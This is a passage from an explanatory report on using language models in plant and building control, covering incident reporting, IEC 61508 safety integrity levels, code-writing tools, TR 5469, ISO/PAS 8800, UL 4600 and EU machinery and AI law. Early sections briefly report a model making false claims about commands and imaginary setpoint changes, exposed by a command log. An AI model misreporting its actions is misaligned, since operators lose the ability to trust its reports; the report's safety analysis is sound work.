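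Most near misses don't become public. The 25 refused commands at Daejeon are known because researchers published them. A commercial plant would have recorded them in a log that no outsider reads. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes a category, "hazards", for events that could have caused harm, but the monitor collects its cases from the news, so it leaves out near misses that aren't reported there.

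Faulty code is even harder to trace. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes a language model that changed "break" to "continue" while moving code between files. This turned an instruction that should have logged an error into an endless loop, which crashed the system. The team found the cause, but this was ordinary software. In a PLC, a similar error might be in a branch that runs only when two pumps fail together. By the time that happens, the project file may name only the engineer who approved the block years earlier, and nobody may remember that a model wrote it.

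Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects strange failures as companies put AI agents in charge of keeping software services running, because agents are among the most complex software ever built. He compares this use of agents to control automation. His forecast is about computer systems, but plants that give agents similar authority would have the same problem.

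### Who would have to report it?

Whether an event is recorded under accident law depends mostly on how bad the harm was, while under AI law it depends on what kind of system was involved.

| Rule | What someone must report |
|---|---|
| OSHA rules, US | A work-related death within 8 hours; a hospital admission, amputation or lost eye within 24 |
| RIDDOR, Great Britain | Deaths, listed injuries, more than seven days off normal work, and listed dangerous occurrences such as a crane collapse |
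| Seveso III Directive, EU | Major accidents with dangerous substances, for example one that kills someone or causes €2 million of damage on site |
| AI Act, EU | Serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, including deaths, serious damage to property and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure |

Workplace rules cover events like the robot injuries in Texas and South Korea, whatever controlled the robots. But OSHA's injury form has fields for what the worker was doing and which object or substance caused the harm, and none for who or what wrote the control program. A complete and accurate form could therefore leave out a language model that contributed to an injury.

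None of the four rules would normally require anyone to report GLM-5.2's imaginary setpoint changes, the anomaly in Chiller 6 or the invented fan motor, because nobody was hurt and nothing broke. Real damage could also go unreported. If the faulty pump program described earlier flooded a basement with clean water, the accident rules would probably apply only if someone was injured. The AI Act's reporting duty would depend on whether the code-writing tool counted as high-risk, which a later section covers.

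Other industries have better reporting schemes. In US aviation, for example, pilots can report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) looks for lessons in nine safety-critical industries, including when reporting should be compulsory and when it should be voluntary. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* offers countries a shared format but doesn't oblige plants to use it. For control systems, a useful report would also need the model's version, the readings it received and the log of commands that reached the controller. At Daejeon, that log exposed the five false claims.

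## What does IEC 61508 require of a language model and of code it writes?

IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, doesn't forbid language models, but a model that carried out a safety function itself could hardly meet the requirements. Code that a model writes has a much better chance, because the finished program can be as readable and predictable as one a person wrote. Engineers have to show, without relying on the model, that the program is correct, which is realistic for a small interlock and gets harder as the program grows. The current edition dates from 2010 and contains almost nothing on AI. The next edition is close to publication, but its 2025 drafts leave much of the treatment of AI to a separate specification, part of which was still a committee draft in April 2026.

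### From a hazard to a number

IEC 61508 starts from a hazard, not from a piece of software. Suppose a reactor could burst if its pressure rose too far. A fault starts such a rise about once every five years, and the company decides that it can tolerate a burst no more than once in 1,000 years. Its engineers add a safety function that closes the feed valve when the pressure passes 12 bar. Each occasion when the function has to act is a demand, and the highest acceptable probability of failure per demand is

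$$\frac{1/1000\ \text{per year}}{1/5\ \text{per year}} = 0.005$$

That figure falls in the range for SIL 2.

| SIL | Probability of failure per demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The low-demand range is for functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, like the reactor's. A robot's speed limit is in constant use, so its range is given as a rate per hour. A SIL applies to the complete function, including the sensor, the logic and the valve. A controller or a program can be suitable for a SIL 2 function, but it doesn't have a SIL of its own.

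Two kinds of fault can defeat the function. Random hardware faults, such as a valve that sticks, happen at rates that engineers can estimate. If hidden dangerous faults occur at a rate *λ* and a technician tests the equipment at intervals of *T*, a fault stays hidden for half an interval on average, so

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

where PFD is the average probability of failure on demand. With one such fault per million hours and a yearly test, the result is 0.0044, just inside the reactor's limit of 0.005.

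Systematic faults are mistakes in the design, the specification or the software, like the misread level switch in the pump program. A second controller gives no protection against them if it runs the same faulty line. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that nobody can in general calculate how likely such failures are. Instead, a developer may claim to have met the target if they have met all the standard's requirements. For software, most of these requirements cover how people specify, write, review and test it, and they get stricter at higher SILs.

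A language model does not fit neatly into either of IEC 61508's categories of failure, random hardware failures and systematic failures. Its errors come from its design, as with other software, but because it chooses tokens randomly, the same reading can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

### 300 demands or 340 years

Testing seems to offer a way round this, since a model that never fails in enough trials must be fairly reliable. If the true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5%, as in the earlier calculation for buildings, gives the highest *p* that the trials leave plausible:

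$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model would have to handle about 300 demands without a failure to show that *p* is below 0.01, the upper limit for SIL 2. A single failure would raise the number to about 470. By the same reasoning, a model performing a function in continuous use would have to run for 3 million hours, or about 340 years, without a dangerous failure. Each higher SIL multiplies these numbers by ten.

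For a low-demand function, a program could test a language model on 300 simulated pressure rises in 10 minutes, at 2 seconds an answer, and on the 30,000 needed for SIL 4 in less than 17 hours. Making the trials representative is harder. Suppose a transmitter has failed in 1 of 50 real demands, and the model gives the wrong answer whenever this happens. If the simulation leaves out failed transmitters, the model can pass all 300 trials with a true failure rate of 2%, which is only good enough for SIL 1.

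High accuracy figures are easy to misuse in the same way. In the first Imperial College heater experiment, GPT-4o gave the right command 99.6% of the time. If every command were a demand, the 0.4% error rate would fall in the SIL 2 range, but it comes from one 40-minute run on one heater and doesn't cover the sensor or the switch.

The count of operating hours has to restart whenever the model changes, because the new version may fail on different inputs or on more of them. In the simulated heater test, the newer GPT-4o controlled the temperature less accurately than GPT-3.5. If a supplier replaces its model every five months, about 820 plants would have to run each version without a dangerous failure to collect 3 million hours before the next replacement. An owner can avoid this by running a fixed version on local computers, but would also have to keep the prompt and the surrounding software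 unchanged.

Even a perfect record might not persuade an assessor. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that statistical evaluation of safety software is controversial. IEC 61508 includes a "proven in use" argument based on past operation, and the third edition revises the annex that explains it (IEC, 2026). The argument still requires a stable product and reliable records of its failures.

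### A language model inside the safety function

The current edition's best-known reference to AI is the entry "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in Part 3's tables of software techniques. The table makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and grades it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. A developer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice to the assessor. The entry predates today's language models and is about software that corrects faults in a running system, so it isn't a general ban on AI and doesn't address AI that writes code.

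ISO and IEC gave fuller guidance, but no requirements, in the technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to TR 5469, mature functional-safety standards don't deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The report lists the fault-correction entry as under review.

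The larger obstacle is that IEC 61508's methods assume engineers can examine software part by part. With ordinary code, an engineer can trace the rule "close the valve above 12 bar" to a particular line, test it at 11.9 and 12.1 bar, and show that every line has a purpose. A prompt can contain the same rule, but it doesn't determine the model's answer the way a line of code would.

TR 5469 explains where the methods fail for models that learn from data. Training examples take the place of a specification, so there are no individual requirements to trace. Engineers also can't verify one protection at a time, because an example added to address one hazard may change how the model responds to another. Adding an instruction to a prompt can presumably do the same. Tests based on the software's structure, such as running every line of code, are also much less useful, because a neural network runs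 the same lines whether its answer is right or wrong.

Variable output is the easier problem to solve. Thinking Machines showed that an owner who controls the hardware can make a model give identical answers to identical prompts. Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* lists 16 properties of safety software from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. Identical answers would help with one of these, repeatability, but they wouldn't provide others, such as predictability, simplicity and understandability, and the ability to modify the software safely. Nobody can work out from the model's weights what it will do at an untested pressure or in an untested combination of faults.

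A note in the draft Part 1 published by BSI, the British standards body, accepts that a person can form part of a safety-related system. Human operators, like language models, are opaque and variable, so this is probably the best argument for allowing a model the same role. But process-safety analysts usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces a risk by no more than a factor of ten, and only if the operator has a clear alarm, a procedure and enough time. A model given the same credit would still provide less risk reduction than a SIL 2 function needs. The reactor needs a factor of 200, and a pressure switch with a few lines of ordinary logic can help provide it at far lower cost.

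### A language model that writes the safety program

A program that closes a valve when the pressure exceeds 12 bar behaves the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it. IEC 61508 therefore treats the tool used to write a program separately from the program itself. The 2010 edition sorts offline tools, which people use before the equipment runs, into three classes.

| Class | What an error in the tool can do | Ordinary example | Use of a language model |
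|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the executable code | Text editor | Summarising a meeting about the project |
| T2 | Hide a fault in the code, but not create one | Test or code-analysis tool | Writing tests, reviewing code |
| T3 | Put a fault into the code | Compiler | Writing or changing code |

A tool's class depends on its use, so an agent such as Siemens' Eigen, which writes code and generates tests, would fall into both T2 and T3 if engineers used it on a safety program. A code-writing model belongs in T3 because that class covers any tool whose output contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code. An engineer's review of the draft doesn't make the model a T1 tool like a text editor, because the model chooses the logic. The review also differs from reviewing a colleague's draft, because the standard requires people to be competent for their work, with suitable training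 and experience, and has no equivalent test for a model.

For a T3 tool, the developer needs evidence that the tool does what its documentation describes. The evidence can come from a history of successful use, tests or both. A compiler can meet this requirement because the definition of its programming language specifies what each instruction means. A language model has no comparable definition of the right output for each request. A new version of the model also needs fresh evidence.

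If that evidence is missing, the 2010 edition instead allows effective measures against the faults that the tool could introduce. This is the realistic option for a language model. Verifying the output can replace trust in the tool, provided the verification would catch any dangerous fault the model might introduce.

An engineer can check a small program in every possible case. The faulty pump program has three inputs (the level signal and the start and stop buttons) and keeps two values from the previous scan, the pump's state and the last level signal. Each can be on or off, so there are 2⁵ = 32 cases. In the 16 cases where the level signal is off, the pump must be off at the end of the scan, but the faulty program leaves it on in six. The corrected program keeps only the pump's state, so it has 16 cases, and the pump is off in all eight where the level signal is off. An engineer could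 check all the cases by hand in half an hour, and the result would be valid regardless of who or what wrote the code.

The number of cases doubles with every added on-off signal. Thirty signals give more than a billion cases, too many to check without software, and timers and temperature readings add many more. Even a model checker may fail to produce a result, as happened with timers in Tu and colleagues' tests. For a larger program, engineers have to combine partial checks such as reviews, simulation, tests and formal verification of the most important properties. This is normal practice with code written by people, but it doesn't verify the program completely, so the case for ignoring the tool is weaker.

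The draft definitions for the third edition distinguish direct verification, which doesn't depend on any other software tool, from indirect verification, which does. An engineer who checks 40 lines of generated code against the specification by reading them verifies them directly. Testing them in a simulator is indirect verification, so the result also depends on the simulator being correct. Because a model that misreads the specification can repeat the mistake in the tests it writes, someone who hasn't seen the generated code should write the safety requirements and expected results, or at least derive them independently.

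Complete verification also won't reveal a mistake in the specification about how the level switch is wired, so engineers still need to test the program on the real tank.

Analog Devices counts more than 200 requirements in the standard that help to produce the 16 properties, and leaves open whether AI-written code can have those properties. A generated program can probably have most of them if people carry out the full process around it. But writing the code is then a small part of the work, so a model that writes it in seconds may save little time on a safety program. A model may be more useful for finding gaps in the program's requirements or suggesting extra tests. A useless extra test does little harm, as long as nobody drops another check because of it.

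### Process plants and IEC 61511

Refineries and chemical plants mostly follow IEC 61511, which applies IEC 61508's approach and its safety integrity levels (SILs) to safety instrumented systems. Manufacturers of safety controllers follow IEC 61508, while plant owners and the engineers who program the controllers for their plants usually follow IEC 61511.

The choice of programming language affects which software rules apply. IEC 61511 has its own rules for languages that restrict what a programmer can do, mainly ladder logic and function block diagrams. For languages without such restrictions, IEC 61511 requires developers to follow Part 3 of IEC 61508, which is more demanding and would normally cover safety code in Structured Text. Language models write Structured Text better than diagrams, so a plant that chose the restricted languages to simplify its safety work would be using the models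 where they make more mistakes.

IEC 61511 also requires a functional safety assessment before the plant takes in hazardous material. The assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team. That person would be well placed to ask which part of the program a model wrote and how the engineers checked it.

For each later change to a program, an engineer has to work out what the change could affect and then repeat the relevant checks. If someone asks a language model to raise one alarm limit, it may rewrite the whole block and alter another line, as in Schneier's account of "break" becoming "continue". A line-by-line comparison of the old and new programs would show this. IEC (2026) lists new requirements in the third edition of Part 3 for regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something else.

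### Where the four positions fall in TR 5469

TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways, by technology and by use. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards aren't enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. No such methods are known for Class III. TR 5469 gives ordinary C++ libraries as an example of Class I and describes deep-learning models as "more likely" to be in Class II or III.

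A general-purpose language model is a deep-learning model with an enormous range of possible inputs and outputs, so Class III seems right for now. A small model that only sorts alarms into four categories would fit Class II better, because a developer could specify and test that task.

The usage levels run from A to D. At level A, the AI is part of the safety system. It can make automatic decisions at A1 but not at A2, for example because it only does diagnostics. At level B, people use the AI only to develop the safety system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the safety function has to act. At level D, separation and limits on the AI's behaviour ensure that it has no effect on the safety function. The definitions don't mention the four positions from the start of this subject, so the placements below are an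 interpretation.

| Position of the model | In ordinary control | If it takes on a safety task |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the program | C | B1 or B2, if it writes a safety program |
| Advises an operator | C | A2, if the operator's response is itself a safety function |
| Chooses setpoints | C | A1, if it sets the pressure at which the valve closes |
| Commands equipment | C | A1, if the command is the safety action |

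Any use in the second column would move to level D if the model couldn't affect a safety function, a condition that the next part of the discussion on plant safety examines. The split between B1 and B2 is unclear because it depends on whether "automated decision-making of the function" is possible, and that phrase could refer to the finished program or to the tool that wrote it. A shutdown program acts automatically, so if the phrase refers to the program, the level is B1 even if an engineer approved every line.

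For a Class III technology, TR 5469 recognises no adequate methods at any level from A1 to C. Taken literally, that rules out using a language model to write safety code. But the report allows engineers to apply existing standards to some results of machine learning after analysing and verifying them. Generated code is far easier to analyse than a network's weights, so there is a good argument for treating the finished program as ordinary software even though the model that wrote it isn't. A developer should agree this with the assessor before starting, because the assessor could reasonably take the stricter view.

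Two researchers at a German occupational-safety institute have also criticised the scheme itself, as it appeared in a draft of TR 5469, in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. They object that the classes depend on whether a technology complies with safety standards, when the report exists because those standards don't cover AI. They also point out that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is, so a model that helps write a SIL 1 function gets the same level as one that helps write a SIL 4 function. This is a fair criticism, and a developer would still need the SIL to decide how much checking is enough.

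Ladkin argues that TR 5469 describes AI as a store of knowledge that other software consults, which doesn't fit a learned controller that continuously sends commands to actuators. That description better fits a language model that answers a request for a setpoint, though his paper explicitly excludes language models. He also notes that courts treat documents like TR 5469 as evidence of what the profession considers good practice. A company that ignored it could therefore face legal trouble after an accident, even though it isn't compulsory.

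### What the next edition will change

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies. Voting on Parts 1, 3 and 7 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the catalogue entry for IEC (2026) still lists Part 1 as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The third edition brings AI into the scope of the standard under the name "software technology class". The draft Part 1 applies to Class I software, and to Class II only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It mentions Class III only in a note, which allows SILs for the hardware that runs such software. BSI's draft of Part 3, the software part, names all three classes in its scope but doesn't explain how the rules differ between them. If the published Part 3 follows the draft Part 1, there will still be no recognised way to use a Class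 III language model in a safety function.

The changes for tools may have more practical effect on language models. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 includes a compulsory annex on confidence in offline tools, with sections on planning their use, classifying them by how people use them, and documenting them for users. The annex and the new definitions of direct and indirect verification suggest that a developer will have to explain more precisely why an error by a code-writing model wouldn't reach the plant.

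TS 22440 will turn the guidance of TR 5469 into requirements. According to BSI, experts on AI and on functional safety are writing it together. Part 1 covers both AI inside a safety function and AI used to design, develop and verify one, according to its German project entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, so the specification should also apply to models that write code. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If the specification comes out after the third edition, developers of Class II systems will rely on a standard that depends on an unfinished document.

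### What would a certificate cover?

Independent assessment companies, not the IEC, certify products. A certificate for a safety controller covers its hardware and built-in software, not the program that an engineer or a language model later writes for it.

Certificates for AI software also cause confusion. TR 5469 notes that TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for converting a trained network into a form that runs efficiently, has a certificate, while the tools for training networks typically don't. Such a certificate is evidence that the conversion and the calculation are correct, but not that the network's answers are. A wrong answer would leave the reactor's valve open even if the software calculated it correctly.

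A useful certificate for a code-writing tool would name the exact model version, the permitted programming languages and the checks the user still has to make. It would also need to state what happens when the supplier updates the model. A certificate for the engineering software around the model, such as the compiler, wouldn't be enough.

A buyer should also find out whether the tool can access safety programs. Siemens' fail-safe S7-1500 controllers accept safety programs only in restricted versions of ladder logic and function block diagrams, so the company's first chatbot, which wrote SCL, couldn't write one directly. Eigen also writes ordinary ladder logic, so a buyer has more reason to check. TIA Portal can protect a safety program with a password, and the simplest precaution is to withhold that password from the agent and keep the program locked while the agent is working.

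## Do ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and European law cover these systems?

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers driverless vehicles and similar machines, so neither covers a language model that runs a factory process or a building. European law does cover factories and buildings, but its strictest AI rules apply to "safety components", which usually don't include tools that advise staff or save energy. Most of those rules haven't taken effect yet. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the AI Act's high-risk rules follow in December 2027 for critical infrastructure and August 2028 for products.

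### Two documents about vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. The first edition, published in December 2024, is still current. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned two preliminary projects for a successor, though the work may continue under another number.

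The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 allows its use as a reference for AI outside a vehicle that can affect the vehicle's safety, such as a roadside system that detects objects, where that field has no guidance of its own. In context, this provision does not extend to industrial or building control. An engineer can still borrow the document's methods for a chiller, but a claim that a building controller "complies with ISO/PAS 8800" has no clear meaning. The document also gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, so it is of little help with models that write PLC code.

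UL, the American safety organisation, published the third and latest edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, in March 2023. The standard covers vehicles that can operate in an autonomous mode, on the assumption that nobody supervises them in normal operation. UL describes its intent more broadly, as covering fully autonomous systems that move, including those for mining, agriculture and maintenance. UL expects later standards to adapt UL 4600 to particular products.

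The table applies both scopes to the systems in factories and buildings. The UL 4600 column is partly interpretation.

| System | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless transport vehicle in a factory | No | Probably |
| Walking humanoid robot | No | Arguable, since it moves but isn't a vehicle |
| Robot arm bolted to the floor | No | No |
| Chiller or BMS | No | No |
| Assistant that advises operators | No | No |

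### What a plant could borrow

ISO/PAS 8800 would add a kind of failure that IEC 61508 handles badly. Besides systematic errors and random hardware errors, ISO/PAS 8800 includes "output insufficiencies", which roughly means that the AI's answer isn't good enough even though nothing has broken. An example would be a model that proposes warm cooling water on a humid day.

The specification addresses such failures through a lifecycle. Engineers turn each hazard into safety requirements for the AI element, with measurements and thresholds. For a chiller, one requirement might be that the model never proposes warmer water when the humidity reading is missing. Engineers then choose a technology and a surrounding design that limit the effect of a wrong answer, and set requirements for the data. They also analyse why answers fall short and monitor the system in use.

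The data requirements are the hardest part to transfer. A carmaker that trains its own pedestrian detector can decide how many night-time pictures the training data must contain. A company that rents a general language model can't inspect or specify the training data. Its data requirements would have to cover the parts it controls, which are the test cases, the readings in the prompt and the documents that the software retrieves. The test cases should include the hottest week on record and a failed sensor as well as ordinary days.

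UL 4600 would add a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. Specifying the environment is important for language models because the same model could be safe in an office and dangerous in a laboratory.

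The standard also has long lists of prompts, which are topics a developer must consider to avoid overlooking hazards. According to UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition's lists were for light road vehicles. Many of the prompts would suit other autonomous systems, but UL didn't try to write full lists for those. A building engineer would therefore have to write many of the prompts. Useful ones might cover what happens when a contractor fits a sensor that reads in Fahrenheit, or when the supplier withdraws the model version that the engineer tested.

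UL 4600's safety performance indicators may be even more useful. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and it tests one claim in the safety case after release. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. A figure such as energy saved can't test a safety claim, because a system can keep saving energy after one of its safety assumptions stops being true.

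### A safety case for chiller setpoints

Suppose a language model chooses the chilled-water temperature for an office building every half hour, and software applies the choice without anyone's approval. The water used to be kept at 7 °C. Warmer water saves energy, so the model is now allowed to choose any temperature from 6 to 12 °C. The same water cools a small server room.

The main claim is that no answer from the model can freeze the chiller or push the server room above 27 °C. Four smaller claims support it.

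| Claim | Evidence before release | Indicator in use |
|---|---|---|
| Only values from 6 to 12 °C reach the chiller | Tests with 5.9, 12.1, 54 and a missing answer | Any value outside the range in the chiller's own log |
| If the model stops answering, the setpoint returns to 7 °C within an hour | Someone unplugs the network cable | Any model setpoint more than an hour old |
| The chiller can't freeze with a setpoint of 6 °C | The manufacturer's limits and a test of the low-temperature cut-out | Any trip of the cut-out |
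| The server room stays below 27 °C with water at 12 °C | A test with the servers at full load | The room's cooling valve fully open for more than 30 minutes |

The safety argument is that the model can affect the equipment only through the setpoint, and that every setpoint it can deliver is safe. Nobody then has to prove that the model is accurate. The safety case does not cover wasted energy or stuffy offices.

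The assumption most likely to fail is that the building stays the same. With the cooling valve fully open, the server room settles at about

$$T_{\text{room}} = T_{\text{water}} + \frac{Q}{k}$$

where *Q* is the heat from the servers and *k* is how much heat the cooling unit removes per degree of difference. If the servers give off 12 kW and *k* is 1 kW per degree, the room can reach 24 °C with water at 12 °C, which passes the test. A year later, someone installs another 6 kW of servers. Water at 12 °C now lets the room reach 30 °C. At the old fixed 7 °C it would have stayed at 25 °C, so whoever bought the servers had no reason to expect trouble. The model and the chiller are exactly as they were, but the fourth claim is now false.

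The valve indicator is meant to give early warning of this. If the room's thermostat is set to 25 °C, the valve stays fully open once the heat passes 13 kW, and the room exceeds 27 °C only above 15 kW. Servers that arrive a few at a time would therefore trigger a warning before the room passes 27 °C, provided the water is near 12 °C that day. If all 6 kW arrive in one afternoon, the warning may come too late, so the room also needs an ordinary temperature alarm. A vendor who cites UL 4600 for a building product should be able to show a buyer a similar argument for the buyer's own building.

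### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are voluntary in factories and offices, but manufacturers have to follow EU machinery law. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. It has no transition period, according to *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* (Launer and Karrasch, 2026), slides from the law firm Osborne Clarke. Standards such as ISO 10218 for robots remain voluntary under the regulation. However, if the EU recognises a standard as harmonised, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

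Manufacturers of some categories of product must bring in a notified body, an independent assessor designated by an EU country. Baker McKenzie (2025) reports that the list of these categories now includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a set of slides from the German machine builders' association VDMA, quotes a second entry for machines with such a system built in. For these machines, the assessor checks only the built-in system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

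The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Most language models are frozen in use, so their weights don't change until the supplier releases a new version. Launer and Karrasch conclude that a fully trained system that no longer evolves isn't covered. Intertek (2025), a testing company, disagrees. It argues that a frozen model's behaviour is still hard to predict because it comes from learning, and that this is the risk the rule addresses. Both have a commercial interest in their reading, since Osborne Clarke advises machine builders and Intertek sells assessments.

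Recital 55 of the Regulation, which Gorenflos López quotes, gives some support to each. It exempts software that cannot learn or evolve *and* is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen language model arguably meets the first condition but hardly the second, because it can respond to requests that nobody programmed it to handle. Gorenflos López notes that many gradations are possible between exempt and clearly covered software, and hopes that official guidance will settle the matter.

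IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the European Commission has released four chapters of its own guide to the regulation, including those on cybersecurity and vibration. In October 2026 the editors still hadn't agreed on the chapter about AI-supported safety functions. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding even when it is finished.

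Until then, a manufacturer that puts a frozen language model in a safety function should plan for assessment by a notified body. The case for doing so is stronger if each prompt includes the results of earlier settings, as in the Yokohama office, because the system's behaviour can then change while its weights stay the same. Whether a notified body is required matters more for small image-recognition networks, since it would be hard for a language model to meet IEC 61508's requirements for a safety function.

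Some of the Regulation's other requirements don't depend on the answer. Launer and Karrasch list several that apply to control systems that are either self-evolving or autonomous. Such a system must not act outside its defined range of movement or shift the limits of a safety function, and it must record data about safety-related decisions. A language model that plans a robot's work could fall under these rules even if it is frozen and has no safety function. The manufacturer also has to consider planned software updates during design, which is harder when another company decides when to replace the model.

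### The AI Act after the summer of 2026

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed it considerably in July 2026. An AI system used in industrial or building control can be high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component in listed critical infrastructure.

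| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus, with a narrower definition of "safety component" |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products, and the deadline for equivalent rules in machinery law |

Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the wording, which covers the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can use standards recognised under the AI Act. Other products, such as lifts and pressure equipment, stay directly under the AI Act.

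Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that this leaves workers' safeguards unsettled for two years. Their example is a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks, in effect replies that the requirements are moving rather than disappearing. It agrees, though, that much depends on what the Commission writes.

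The wait comes mostly from the delay to the high-risk rules. Before the Omnibus, they would have applied to products from August 2027, and they now start in August 2028 for other products too. Moving machinery out of the AI Act also means that it will have no directly applicable AI rules if the Commission misses its deadline, or if Parliament or the EU governments object to the Commission's text. The forklift's maker would still have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements.

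For critical infrastructure, the list that Gorenflos López quotes covers only safety components used in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The supply of heating includes district heating networks, but not an ordinary office's heating, and refineries as such aren't listed. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document and log what the systems do, and design them so that people can oversee them. A utility that uses such a system must keep the logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

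If a supplier has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the European Union's rules start, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Replacing a system's language model would probably be a significant change, so suppliers of systems that contain one may lose this exemption sooner than makers of other equipment.

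An engineering firm could also turn a general AI system into a safety component for a waterworks. The firm would then become the provider and take on the legal duties. The original provider would have to share documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Providers of general chatbots therefore have a reason to include this restriction in their terms.

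### What "safety component" leaves out

Under the new definition, an AI component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Union excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Most language-model products on sale for plants and buildings fit that list. The provider decides the intended purpose, so a vendor that advertises fewer accidents rather than lower bills may be describing a safety function.

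But a separate paragraph still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if its provider sells it as an optimiser. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) puts this more cautiously, saying that assistance and optimisation tools "will not automatically" face the high-risk obligations if their failure poses no such risk.

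The table shows how European law might apply to some uses if they were in the EU. This is an interpretation, since no court has ruled on the new wording.

| Use | Safety component? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes an ordinary PLC program | No, because the agent isn't part of the machine | No |
| A model chooses office temperatures | No | No |
| An assistant explains alarms at a waterworks | Only if a wrong explanation would endanger people | Only in that case |
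| A model plans a robot's work with hot castings | Probably, because a wrong plan could burn someone | Usually not |
| A model decides when to shut a valve in a gas network to prevent an explosion | Yes | Yes |

The robot's planner can be a safety component under the AI Act if its failure would be dangerous, but a machine's AI is high-risk only if product law also requires an outside assessment. Machinery law requires one for AI only when the system ensures a safety function, which the planner doesn't. The part of the definition about dangerous failures therefore has little effect on most machines. It has much more effect on waterworks and power grids, where the AI Act doesn't make high-risk status depend on an outside assessment.

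Whether the waterworks assistant is a safety component will probably cause the most argument. Emerson's agents for power and water plants act only with human approval, so their maker can fairly call them assistance. But if operators come to rely on an assistant during emergencies, a wrong explanation could do serious harm. The chiller in the safety case is easier to classify. Its range limits and cut-out make a wrong setpoint harmless, so the evidence for the safety case is also good evidence that the model isn't a safety component.

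A code-writing agent stays outside even if its program later injures someone, because the program running on the PLC is ordinary software. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents therefore wouldn't cover the faulty pump program. Machinery law would still apply to a machine that a manufacturer sold with such a program.

Makers of tools outside the high-risk category can still be liable for damage those tools cause. Launer and Karrasch explain that software and AI systems count as products under the EU's new product liability rules, and that an injured person doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was negligent. If the claim is plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence. For a building controller, that would presumably include the prompts, the model version and the log of setpoints, so a vendor has good reason to keep them even where the AI Act doesn't require it.

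## Is a plant safe if the model stays outside its safety system?

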